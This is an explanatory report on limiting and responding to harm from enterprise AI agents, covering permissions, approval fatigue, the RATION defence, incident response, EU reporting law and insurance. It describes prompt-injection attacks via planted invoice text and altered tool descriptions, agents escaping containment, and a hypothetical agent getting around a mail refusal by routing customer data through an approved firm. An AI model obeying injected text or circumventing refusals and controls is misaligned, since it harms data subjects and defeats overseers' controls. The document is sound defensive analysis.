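Removing the runs in which a model suspected a test only partly solves the problem. OpenAI left out every replayed task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, so awareness is less likely to explain the whole difference. But the filter finds only suspicions that a model writes down, and Astra writes down less than its predecessor did.

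These tests also lack the detection and false-alarm rates that would show how well they predict behaviour in use. To calculate those rates, researchers would have to score many agents before approval, follow them in real companies, and count how many low-risk agents later went beyond their tasks and how many high-risk ones never did. OpenAI treats its replay as an additional signal about its own internal use, not as a direct measure of safety elsewhere.

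The claim that an assessor can rate intent before approval is therefore the least supported. An assessor can still reasonably use such tests to choose between two models or to check whether a clearer instruction helps, preferably with the company's own tools and typical tasks.

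## How permissions and approvals limit damage, and where they fail

A payment limit works the same way whether or not anyone can measure an agent's intent. Supporters of all four views therefore recommend much the same controls, though for different reasons. Some of these controls work whatever the agent does, while others depend on the agent obeying an instruction or an employee paying attention.

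### One payment request, step by step

Suppose a clerk asks the invoice agent to pay a printing firm's March invoices, which total $3,200. One invoice contains hidden instructions to pay into a different bank account and email the company's supplier list to a stranger. Each control that the request meets is recommended by OpenAI's guide for security leaders, by Clinton, or by the joint guide from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners.

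The agent has its own account and cryptographic keys, so investigators can tell its actions from the clerk's. The company's systems also refuse any agent that isn't in a central register. Neither measure protects against the hidden text, because an agent that follows an attacker's instructions is still registered and still uses its own account and keys.

The clerk's request then produces a task token, a digital record of who asked, which agent is working and what the task allows. Systems can use it to refuse work that the clerk has no right to request. The joint guide describes what can happen without that check. An agent has wide access so that it can install security patches, and an insider from outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. A token can't correct a vague purpose, though. A task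 described as "deal with the printing firm" might be read as allowing the agent to sign a new contract.

Next, the agent's software exchanges the token for a credential that works only for the payment system and soon expires. Anyone who stole this credential would have little time to use it, whereas the attacker in the Drift case used stolen tokens for about ten days. Clinton adds that the environment where the agent works should never hold a credential worth stealing. In Claude Cowork's remote sessions, a separate proxy adds the credential to each request. This prevents a leak, but the proxy would also add it to a harmful request.

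Before any money moves, the payment system compares the payment with the purchase order, the bank account on file and the daily limit. A payment to the changed account number fails this check, whatever led the agent to use it. The system must repeat the check for every request, because an attacker can exploit a permission checked only at start-up.

A check enforces only the rules that somebody wrote. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The gym's booking system apparently accepted both changes, and the assistant's user could not have added a check to that system.

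An allowlist can stop the email to the stranger by limiting the agent to named outside destinations. For email, the list has to cover recipients as well as servers, since every message leaves through the same mail server. Clinton calls control of outgoing traffic the strongest defence against prompt injection. But an allowlist doesn't restrict what the agent sends to an approved destination, and a researcher used this gap to get files out of Claude Cowork through Anthropic's own service.

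Finally, a person approves the payment, because the company may not be able to recover the money. A careful clerk could catch a mistake that every rule allowed, such as paying for brochures that never arrived, but this check provides no protection if the clerk approves without reading.

### Removing an action from the tool list

A company that never wants an agent to delete records can say so in the agent's instructions or remove the delete function from its tools. Clinton recommends removing the function. An instruction is more text for the model to weigh against its task and everything else it has read. If the function has been removed, the software around the model cannot run it, however good the reasons for deletion seem.

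*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a model asked to transfer $2,000 under a written policy that limited each transfer to $1,000. Without tools, the model refused. With a transfer tool and only the written policy, it sent $1,000 twice. When the software enforced the limit, the model attempted a single $2,000 transfer, which failed. This is only one example. To stop repeated smaller transfers, a company would also need to cap the total.

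*The Troy Moment* (2026) kept the instruction the same and changed the tools. In runs with a forged authorisation, one model made a protected edit in none of seven runs with narrow tools and in two of seven with open-ended ones. Chance could easily explain that difference. The model considered the edit in one run with the narrow tools and in five with the open-ended ones.

Narrow tools can also prevent accidental damage. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that guidelines alone could not make coding agents with only coarse tools edit precisely, and that the guidelines introduced new failures. A tool that changes one named function can't accidentally overwrite the rest of the file. The paper still recommends guidelines alongside such tools, because a narrow tool doesn't help the agent judge how far a change should extend.

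Removing a tool from an agent blocks an action only if no other tool can perform it. Clinton warns that an agent could delete a production resource through an engineer's browser or command line.

### Two permissions that are dangerous together

A company that reviews each permission separately might let an agent read the supplier list and also let it send email. Either permission does little harm alone, but together they create a way for data to leak. OpenAI gives this example and another, in which an agent that can run system commands and has unrestricted network access can bypass higher-level controls.

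The number of tool combinations grows quickly, because $n$ tools form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. An agent with 20 tools has 190 pairs. Assessors can shorten the work by labelling each tool according to whether it reads outsiders' text, reads sensitive data, or sends or changes something, and then examining only the combinations of labels.

The joint guide recommends dividing functions among separate agents and strictly limiting what passes between them. The dangerous combination returns if the agent that reads can freely message the agent that sends, much as Anthropic's incident-response agent reached the company's code through another agent. If an email agent also reads web pages, Clinton suggests letting it write drafts and having a person send them.

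### RATION and the risk allowance

Checks on single actions also miss harm that builds up over several actions. A line planted in a log file might lead an agent to restart a service so often that nobody can use it, even though the agent has permission for each restart. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each task a risk allowance and tracking how much of it the agent has used. The team is mainly from Purdue University and Perplexity, which sells AI agents.

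Before a task starts, a language model turns the limits in the user's request into rules, such as one permitted recipient, at most $200 per transfer or at most three emails. It also matches the request to a category of earlier tasks. Records of those tasks provide a list of the usual tools and allowances for tool calls, for calls that change data or contact outsiders, and for tokens. Each allowance is the level that 95% of the earlier harmless runs stayed within.

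While the agent works, ordinary software checks every call without using a language model. It blocks a call that breaks a rule from the request or uses an unlisted tool. If a call would exceed an allowance, the software holds it, prompts the agent to reconsider, and raises the allowance by half. The agent can then propose the same call again. After $n$ of these pauses, an allowance that started at $T_0$ has grown to

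$$T_n = T_0 \times 1.5^n$$

An allowance of eight data-changing calls would grow to about 40 after four pauses. The allowances therefore slow an agent down without capping its total calls, and a model that an attacker may have deceived decides whether to continue. Du and colleagues suggest that a company could refer such calls to the user.

They compared RATION with 13 other defences on four sets of simulated tasks. They chose GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 as the agents' models partly because attacks on these models still succeed often enough to measure. The table shows results for the two harder sets. CaMeL processes untrusted content in isolation, and Tool Filter restricts which tools the agent can use.

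| Tasks | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | None | 38.7% | 65.7% | 80.7% |
| DTap | RATION | 16.5% | 69.1% | 80.4% |
| DTap | CaMeL | 28.4% | 58.3% | 68.7% |
| DTap | Tool Filter | 11.2% | 27.3% | 29.0% |
| AgentDyn | None | 53.7% | 55.1% | 68.3% |
| AgentDyn | RATION | 1.4% | 57.3% | 63.3% |
| AgentDyn | CaMeL | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
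| AgentDyn | Tool Filter | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

RATION more than halved successful attacks on DTap while barely reducing the useful work the agent completed, though about one attack in six still succeeded. On AgentDyn, the agent completed five percentage points fewer tasks with RATION when not under attack, but the margin of error was about 12 points either way. Tool Filter and CaMeL stopped nearly every AgentDyn attack, but they also prevented the agent from completing its tasks.

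Most of the protection came from the limits in the user's own request, which cut the attack success rate in DTap's telecom tasks from 42.3% to 14.7%. Adding the list of usual tools lowered it to 6.4%, and adding the allowances did not change it further. The allowances helped more on AgentDyn, where they cut the rate from 5.9% to 1.4%. A company without RATION could probably get part of the benefit by having staff state recipients, amounts and totals precisely, provided its systems enforce those limits.

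RATION also reduced harm that had no attacker behind it. When a requested web page was missing, agents without a defence acted unsafely in 83.3% of runs, mostly by probing other parts of the site. None did so with RATION, although the test had only 12 tasks, so the true rate could be as high as 20%. The method achieved this reduction without estimating what the agent was trying to do.

Attackers who knew how RATION worked and could make up to 200 attempts per task succeeded in up to 15.7% of the telecom tests. They did this by altering the descriptions of the agent's tools, and RATION's design depends on attackers being unable to reach those descriptions. In one case, the agent correctly looked up a bill of $75.89 but told the user it was $80.00. RATION checks the agent's tool calls but not its answers, so it didn't catch the change. Restoring trusted descriptions cut the success rate to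 1.2%.

A company might see weaker results than these because the allowances in the tests came from earlier runs of similar tasks in the same benchmark, and a new agent has no such history. The software also has little to check when a tool accepts any command.

### How closely people read approval requests

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier figure of 93%. Most requests may be harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts.

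Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as requests accumulate. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers caught only six of the commands that Anthropic's automated judge missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from the judge's 89% to 89.6%. The testers had no systems of their own at stake, so employees protecting their own company's data might do better.

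Setting rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. That group blocked a smaller share of the overreaching actions, by about 20 percentage points, than people who were asked to approve each action.

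The group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when prompted. Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't show why the group with rules approved more. It does suggest that a company should use "never" for actions it has already decided against.

The wording of an approval request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval prompt gave them too little information. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected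 resource and the destination.

A refusal can be ambiguous too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that permission systems distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. If the clerk rejects a payment to an unfamiliar account, the agent might reasonably try another payment method unless the clerk can rule out paying that account at all. The paper also warns against treating repeated approvals as evidence of a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue.

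Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, which suggests that people are more willing to object to a plan than to a single command. Some of those rejections are probably about quality rather than safety. Even so, a clerk who sees one list of 40 payments with the three unusual ones marked is more likely to notice a problem than one who answers 40 separate prompts.

### Unchanged permissions, changed agent

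Permissions don't change when a company upgrades the model, but the agent may use them differently, as Anthropic's incident-response agent did. Tools can also change. OpenAI warns that a connector the company approved as read-only may gain write access after an update. It recommends keeping new functions switched off until their owner has reviewed them.

Several AI developers found in 2026 that agents had escaped environments meant to contain them, including in the Hugging Face intrusion, so configuring an agent to be isolated doesn't prove that it is. The joint guide recommends regularly testing whether an agent can get around its safeguards. A company could run such a test each time it changes the model, using the agent's real tools and a harmless target. The test should include indirect routes, such as reading a backup copy of a forbidden file.

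### What the Five Eyes agencies ask of companies

The joint guide comes from cyber security agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies involved, announced it on 1 May. The agencies say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering whether removing a low-value process would be safer than automating it with an agent.

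For organisations that do use agents, their other recommendations include:

- Verify identity and permission at every request, and issue credentials for privileged actions only when the agent needs them.
- Allow only approved tools, in approved versions.
- Stop agents from changing their own privileges.
- Let designers or operators, and never the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval.
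- Hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.
- Make agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default.
- Define in policy who is legally accountable and who owns the risk.

The agencies recommend OWASP's and MITRE's catalogues of attacks as well as STPA, so their advice draws on both security and safety engineering. They don't say exactly what counts as low-risk. They apparently expect some organisations to use agents for more than low-risk tasks, since they also recommend that several agents and a person agree on high-stakes actions.

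### The cost of tight limits

Companies that keep agents to simple, low-risk work may lose much of the benefit of using them. Das and Aryan (2026), in *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance*, report a survey of 500 large companies by the IT company Infosys and HfS Research. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks, and 16% had deployed agents across the whole enterprise. Only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. The survey does not show how much useful work this caution prevented, and ordinary software might do some of those rules-based tasks just as well.

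Strict controls can also lead people to avoid them. OpenAI shares Clinton's concern that staff will turn to less supervised tools, though neither gives a figure for how often this happens. Anthropic reports similar behavior within an approved product, Claude Code. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed the checks or told the software to stop asking about system commands. Anthropic notes that isolation also adds work, because someone has to configure each new capability.

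The usual reply is that a company can start with narrow authority and widen it. The Five Eyes agencies recommend this, and GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* gives the condition that autonomy should increase only as confidence and assurance mature. OpenAI wants a company to document likely failures and abuses, and decide which sensitive actions need approval, before each expansion. For the invoice agent, the stages might be:

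| Stage | What the agent may do | What the company needs before going further |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | Read invoices and prepare payments for a clerk to release | A low rate of corrections, and evidence that clerks are reading the drafts |
| Small payments | Pay invoices that match a purchase order, up to $500 each and $5,000 a day | Few duplicates or refused requests, and no success with planted hostile invoices |
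| Larger payments | Pay matched invoices up to $5,000 each and $50,000 a day, with a person still approving new suppliers and contracts | A fresh review before adding any other power |

A clean record is limited evidence that an agent is reliable. If an agent completes $n$ tasks without a serious failure, and future tasks resemble those, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about $3/n$. After 1,000 invoices without a serious failure, the rate could be up to about 0.3%, or 150 serious failures in a year of 50,000 invoices.

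Approval fatigue can distort the record from the drafting stage. Clerks who release nearly everything will report few corrections, so the agent will look ready for more authority. The company can test for this by adding a few deliberately wrong drafts, blocking their payment, and counting how many the clerks catch.

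## Whether intent should change monitoring and incident response

Some harmful actions will get past every permission and approval, and a company then has to respond before it knows the cause. Suppose an account manager asks an AI sales agent to send the company's customer list to its delivery carrier. The agent instead emails the list, with the names, addresses and order histories of 12,000 people, to a mailing house. The cause could be an attacker, a mix-up, or the agent's own attempt to get around an obstacle. Specialists disagree about how much the cause should change the response.

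### What the records have to show

An investigator has to connect the account manager's request to the email that left the company. OpenAI's guide for security leaders lists the minimum telemetry for this. For the customer list, the records might look like this:

| Record | Entry for this event | What it helps an investigator establish |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating person | The account manager, from her own login | Whether a person asked for the list to go out |
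| Agent | The sales agent, with its model version and current instructions | Which other agents could have the same fault |
| Task | Send the customer list to the carrier | Whether the email was out of scope |
| Context and policy | References to the messages the agent had read, and the rule that let the email through | Whether hostile text reached the agent |
| Tool and destination | Outgoing mail, to an address at the mailing house | Who now holds the list |
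| Approvals and refusals | No approval required; any earlier attempt that the mail system refused | Whether the agent had already met a limit |
| Result | Delivered at 14:06 with 12,000 rows attached | How much data left the company |

An investigator needs the refusals to tell a workaround from a mistake, but they are easy to leave out because nothing happened as a result.

Information about an agent's actions is spread across several systems. The gateway that checks requests to company systems records what the agent attempted and under whose authority. The computer running the agent shows what state it was in, and the software around the model can help explain the purpose of an action. OpenAI recommends collecting identifiers that link these records to each other and to the company's existing security logs.

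An agent's own summary of its actions is a poor substitute for independent logs. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber advises companies to log every action at system level, in a store the agent cannot alter, and to check the agent's claims against it. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI staff saw an alert in June but let the tests continue. Zack Korman, who runs another security firm, therefore overstates the failure when he says in the same article that OpenAI "had all the logs" and still caught none of it. A company should check both that its systems would record a serious event and that its responders would recognise it.

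### The privacy cost of prompts and reasoning

A complete record would include every prompt, every document the agent read and all its written reasoning. For this event, it would put a second copy of 12,000 people's details in the log, where more employees could read them and a thief could steal them. Reasoning can also be sensitive, as the recruitment agent that opened sick-leave files might have written down guesses about an employee's health that appear nowhere else.

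OpenAI warns that storing prompts can create privacy obligations and that reviewing them, especially with another agent, can itself cause a leak. It recommends keeping details of each decision and references to the material, and redacting or minimizing sensitive content. A reference might give a customer file's name, version and number of rows.

That is enough to work out how much data left and who received it, but often not why. Someone has to read the original message to find a planted instruction, and may need the agent's reasoning, which the model's supplier may not make available, to find out whether the agent noticed a rule. Forrester calls the reasoning trace "the new stack trace", but it is much more likely than an ordinary stack trace to contain a customer's personal history. A company that wants to classify events by intent therefore has to store more private material than one that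 classifies them by damage.

One workable compromise is to keep the short records for a year and the full text for 30 days, with the full text in a separate store that responders can open only for a named incident. The right periods depend on how long the company usually takes to notice a problem. If a leak went undiscovered for three months, the full text from that time would already have been deleted under a 30-day limit.

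### Stop, revoke, contain, recover, learn

Responders should first end the agent's run, along with anything it has started elsewhere, such as a scheduled job or a request to another agent. They should save its memory and recent messages before wiping anything. OpenAI's staff lost the agents' messages in July by rebuilding the package service too soon.

Revoking the agent's credentials is separate from stopping the agent. If the sales agent has given a mail service a queue of 40 messages and a token that is valid for an hour, the service may keep sending after the agent has stopped. Conversely, an agent that loses access to the customer database still has the list in its context and can send it with any tool that works. Responders also have to trace the tokens that the agent has already obtained, because blocking new ones leaves the old ones valid until they expire or someone cancels them.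 In the Drift thefts, stopping the chat agent would not have stopped the thief, who was using the tokens directly.

Containment means limiting the further effects of a completed action. Here, responders would block further mail to the mailing house, ask it to delete the list, and find out whether anyone there has opened or forwarded the list. OpenAI recommends removing the narrowest risky capability, which in this case might be the ability to send attachments. The sales agent could then return to answering routine questions once it is safe to restart.

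Recovery depends heavily on earlier preparation. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* describes a coding agent that deleted PocketOS Software's production databases in April 2026. The deletion took nine seconds, too fast for anyone to stop it. The backups were also lost, and the most recent surviving copy was three months old. A backup outside the agent's reach would have helped far more than a faster response team. Backups can't undo a disclosure, however, and the most a company can usually get after one is a credible assurance that the recipient has deleted the data.

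The last stage is to change the policy or test that let the event happen. OpenAI also advises companies to write down in advance who responds and what must be true before an agent restarts, and to rehearse their response to an attempted transfer of sensitive data. OpenAI would let software carry out containment steps that people have already approved, and leave serious or ambiguous cases to human responders.

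### A security incident or a correction ticket

Forrester argues that security leaders may now face a choice they haven't had before, between opening an incident investigation and filing a ticket in Jira, a work-tracking program, to have the agent's behaviour corrected. It recommends responding in proportion to the intent behind the event, but its public post doesn't specify which kinds of intent should lead to which response.

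OpenAI treats any failure or misuse as an incident if it causes, or could plausibly cause, an unauthorised effect. Severity depends on the effective blast radius and the effect that actually occurred. Responders ask what changed, what is still active and whether other deployments may be exposed.

Forrester is mainly discussing what kind of response to start, and OpenAI is mainly discussing how serious the event is, so they disagree less than it seems. But in practice the choice of response also sets the urgency, because an incident usually brings in an on-call team and lawyers, while a ticket may wait behind others.

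The two rules can be tried on the customer list. In each version below, the same 12,000 records reach the same mailing house:

- **Injected instruction.** An outsider's email contained hidden text saying that the carrier had a new address. The address belonged to a mailbox at the mailing house that the attacker had taken over.
- **Mistaken address.** The two firms have similar names, and the agent picked the wrong one from the address book.
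- **Shortcut.** The mail system refused to send customer data to the carrier because nobody had put it on the approved list. The agent found that the mailing house was approved, sent the list there, and asked it to pass the list on.

Under OpenAI's rule, all three start at the same severity because the same data has leaked. Their ratings may then differ, because the injected version is worse. The hidden text may still be in the mailbox, where other agents can read it, and a thief won't delete the list on request. Responders learn these facts by tracing the cause, without having to rate the agent's intent.

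Under Forrester's approach, the injected version would presumably be an incident, and the mistaken address could be a ticket. Two responders could reasonably send the shortcut to different queues, because the agent deliberately got round a refusal but was trying to complete an honest request, and nobody meant to hurt the customers.

The more serious difficulty is that in the first hour, responders may know only that the list went to the wrong firm, not why. If they guess that it was a mix-up and file a ticket at 5 p.m. on Friday, someone may not open it until 9 a.m. on Monday. If it was an attack, the attacker would have had 64 hours to use the list and possibly the company's other agents.

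Much of the work is the same whatever the cause turns out to be:

| Step | Injected instruction | Mistaken address | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the run and revoke access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contain the disclosure | Warn the mailing house that an attacker controls a mailbox | Ask the mailing house to delete the list and confirm this | Do the same, and find out whether it forwarded the list to the carrier |
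| Hunt for an attacker | Search for the hidden text, its sender and other targets | Only until the records rule out an attack | Only until the records rule out an attack |
| Correct the cause | Stop outside text from changing a recipient | Correct the address book and check each recipient against the task | Make a refusal send the task to a person; test the model on refused tasks and consider replacing it |
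| Check sister agents | Those that read the same mailbox or shared notes | Those that use the same address book | Those that use the same model and have met refusals |

The company should check sister agents in every case, but where it looks would depend on the case. If it searched only for agents with the same address book, it would miss the ones that work around refusals. Replacing the model makes most sense when the agent took the shortcut, and even then, giving the agent a clearer way to report a blocked task might work better. A company that rents its model usually can't retrain it and would have to report the behaviour to the developer.

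Forrester has a stronger case if the mail system blocks the email in all three versions and nothing gets out. A wrong address then probably deserves no more than a ticket. The hidden instruction deserves an investigation because the attacker may try again. So does an agent that keeps looking for another route after being blocked, since the next route may be open. Treating every small deviation as an incident would also overwhelm responders, so they need a way to sort out harmless attempts.

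It therefore seems sensible for evidence about cause or intent to raise the level of response, but not for an early guess at an innocent explanation to lower it once data has left. Even modest evidence can justify raising it. A log showing that the agent was refused and then tried again to get the same result is enough to restrict the agent, even if nobody can establish why it tried again.

### Reporting duties under GDPR and DORA

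European privacy law supports starting from the effect. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the "accidental or unlawful" destruction, loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or access to it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, explains in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) that security incidents include failures in a company's internal processing as well as outside attacks. The customer list incident would be a confidentiality breach in all three versions. If an agent mistakenly deleted the only copy of the list, that would be an availability breach.

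GDPR.eu's *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority* requires the company to notify its regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The cause of a breach can affect that risk, but through the recipient's intent rather than the agent's. A list in a thief's hands is more dangerous than one that an honest firm has already deleted.

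A company doesn't need to determine the cause before it reports. The EDPB confirms that the company can supply the required information in phases. If the company counts as aware when someone files the Friday ticket, only eight of the 72 hours remain on Monday morning.

Banks, insurers and many other financial firms also have to follow the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). It defines an ICT-related incident (one involving information and communication technology) as an event, or a series of linked events, that the firm did not plan and that compromises the security of its systems and harms its data or services. This definition does not require malice, and the German financial regulator, BaFin, repeats it in *How does DORA define "ICT-related incident"?* (2025). DORA separately defines a cyber-attack as a malicious ICT-related incident.

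Malice does affect which incidents a firm must report. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets two routes by which an incident that affects critical services becomes "major", the level at which reporting is compulsory. The ordinary route requires the incident to meet at least two thresholds. They include:

- effects on more than 10% of the clients using the service, or more than 100,000 clients
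- a duration of more than 24 hours
- an impact in two or more member states
- costs and losses above €100,000
- a data loss that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements

The other route requires only successful, malicious and unauthorised access to the firm's systems that may result in data losses. Such access also counts as affecting critical services.

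Suppose the company is a bank and the 12,000 people are 8% of its clients. The mistaken address might meet only the data-loss threshold. If so, the bank would not have to report it under DORA. The injected version could count as a major incident solely because it was malicious. A lawyer might question whether an attacker who only sent an email had "access" to the bank's systems, but a cautious bank would probably report it anyway. No malicious person caused the shortcut, so the bank would most naturally assess it under the ordinary thresholds.

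Here an incident's cause does matter under the law, but the test is an attacker's malice, and there is no separate category for an agent's intent. The incident's effects also count, so if the bank left the mistaken address in a queue over the weekend, the incident could pass the 24-hour threshold and become major.

The European Commission's rules also give larger firms a reason to record the causes of small events. Incidents with the same apparent root cause count as one major incident if at least two occur within six months and together they meet the criteria. Two small leaks from different agents could count together if both came from the same address book. These rules may change, because the Commission proposed amendments to DORA in November 2025, shown in a marked-up version by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025).

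### Liability for agents without intentions

After reporting the breach, the company may face claims from customers. Many legal rules depend on what the person who caused the harm intended, so the company might argue that it isn't liable because its software had no intentions. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that US law should reject this defense.

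One legal argument starts from the premise that current AI agents lack intentions in the human sense. If liability required intention, companies could avoid liability by using an agent instead of a person. The law already deals with similar problems in two ways. It can ascribe an intention, as when it treats someone who knows that harm is substantially certain as having intended it. Or it can ignore intention and judge the conduct by an external standard, such as reasonable care.

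Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They would also hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to a standard of reasonable care, even where a human who did the same thing would be liable only for acting with recklessness, knowledge or purpose. Where people already owe more than reasonable care, the same higher standard would apply when they use AI. For example, an investment adviser who owes clients the highest care would still owe it after handing the work to an agent.

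They would drop the mental test because it exists largely to protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a person accused of making threats understood how frightening the words were. Without that requirement, people might avoid lawful speech for fear of making a mistake. An AI program has no such liberty, so this reason for the test does not apply to it.

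In the customer list case, a court following Ayres and Balkin's approach would examine the company's precautions. It might ask why the agent could send 12,000 records without approval, whether anyone had tested it with hostile emails, and what happened after earlier refusals. The cause would still help the court identify which precaution was missing. If the logs recorded the agent getting round refusals before, the company would find it harder to argue that the shortcut was unforeseeable.

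*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about negligence claims for personal injury, argues that a novel or obscure chain of causes should not excuse an AI developer. If courts applied the same reasoning to data losses, a company that had foreseen a leak of its customer list could not escape liability just by arguing that nobody could have predicted how the agent would cause it.

Other scholars think evidence about an agent's behaviour should have a larger role. Gervais and Nay's *The Phantom Agent* (2026) cites experiments in which agents persisted in goals and formed new strategies. It proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a specific purpose. This doesn't require making the agent a legal person. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the paper separates legal status from the attribution of intent and responsibility, and conduct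 may still be attributable to developers, users or other people.

Both proposals leave people and companies responsible, so their conclusions differ less than their premises. But the factors Gervais and Nay propose would give lawyers more reason to seek an agent's plans and reasoning. Both proposals come from scholars, and courts may not adopt either.

### What insurance covers

Insurance policies have traditionally covered AI without mentioning it. Fenwick, another law firm, explains that a cyber policy could cover a data breach involving an AI system, and technology errors and omissions (E&O) insurance could cover liability for faulty software. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* quotes a researcher at the cyber insurer Coalition who thinks E&O insurance may cover some incorrect chatbot outputs.

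Companies can rely on insurance less than they used to. Fenwick reports that in January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard US policy forms introduced a generative AI exclusion for commercial general liability policies. *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (Jeziorski, 2026) reports that insurers are also adding broad AI exclusions when companies renew cyber and errors and omissions policies. Some insurers explicitly cover AI, but Fenwick says exclusions are more common.

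The three versions of the customer-list event could therefore lead to different insurance claims. A policy that covers only attacks might pay if the disclosure resulted from an injected instruction but not if it resulted from a mistaken address, while one that also covers accidental disclosure might pay in both cases. A broad AI exclusion could rule out all three claims, because an agent sent the email each time.

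Intent also makes insurance coverage less certain, because liability policies commonly exclude harm that the policyholder expected or intended. The agent isn't the policyholder, and the company did not want the list sent to another firm, so there is a good argument that the exclusion shouldn't apply to the shortcut. But an insurer might point to the agent's deliberate choice, particularly if the company's own incident record uses Forrester's phrase "purposeful harm". A factual entry, such as "the mail system refused the message and the agent sent the list to another firm", gives investigators more information and leaves less room for that dispute.

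Before renewal, a CISO can ask the insurer whether cover requires an outside attacker, whether any AI exclusion applies whenever an agent was involved in the loss, and whose intent counts under an intentional-acts exclusion. The policy should state the answers clearly.

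## One agent assessed with and without an intent score

An intent score is useful only if it would change what a company does. One way to test this is to assess the same agent without the score and then with it. Suppose an online retailer's agent handles 100,000 refund requests a year. It reads customers' emails and order records, can refund up to $200 at a time, and can send email. All the figures for this agent, including the probabilities, are invented.

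### The price of each cause

NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) describes multiplying likelihood by harm as a common way to calculate risk. It also distinguishes single loss expectancy (the cost of one event) from annualised loss expectancy (the expected cost over a year).

| Cause | Assumption | Cost of one event | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | The agent wrongly pays 0.2% of requests | $60 on average | $12,000 |
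| Attack | Two campaigns a year each take 50 refunds of $200 an hour for 24 hours | $240,000 | $480,000 |
| Out-of-scope disclosure | There is a 1% chance each year that the agent sends the customer file to an outsider | $2,000,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | | | $512,000 |

The disclosure is the agent's own choice. For example, it might email the whole customer file to a courier because that seems the quickest way to trace one lost parcel.

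The attack accounts for about 94% of the total, and its cost depends heavily on how long each campaign lasts. The agent normally receives about 11 requests an hour, so 50 fraudulent refunds an hour should stand out. If staff stopped a campaign after four hours, it would cost $40,000 instead of $240,000 for a full day. But Zenity's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* reports that companies take hours or even days to detect and respond to agent incidents. ITPro's *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information* cites an IBM survey in which organisations had an average of 54 agent incidents a year, 17% of which took more than four hours to contain. A full day is therefore a cautious but plausible assumption.

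The $20,000 for disclosure is an annual average, based on a 1% chance of losing $2 million and a 99% chance of losing nothing. The assessor should record both the $20,000 and the $2 million, because an executive who could accept a $20,000 loss may have no authority to accept a $2 million one.

### Adding a cap and an email restriction

The company now adds two controls. The payment system caps refunds that have no matching return at $5,000 in any 24-hour period and passes any beyond that to a clerk. The mail system lets the agent write only to the customer on the case.

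An attacker taking $10,000 an hour would reach the cap in half an hour. Two 24-hour campaigns a year could then cost at most $10,000, provided the attacker can't fake a return. The warehouse should therefore record a return only after someone has checked the goods, since an attacker could otherwise get around the cap by returning an empty box.

The cap limits the daily loss but not the total. An attacker who took $5,000 every day for a year would get $1,825,000, so the company also needs an alarm that goes off when refunds stay near the cap. The cap could also inconvenience honest customers. At an average of $60 per refund, it allows 83 refunds a day without a return, or about 30% of the day's requests. A retailer that loses a lot of parcels might need a higher cap.

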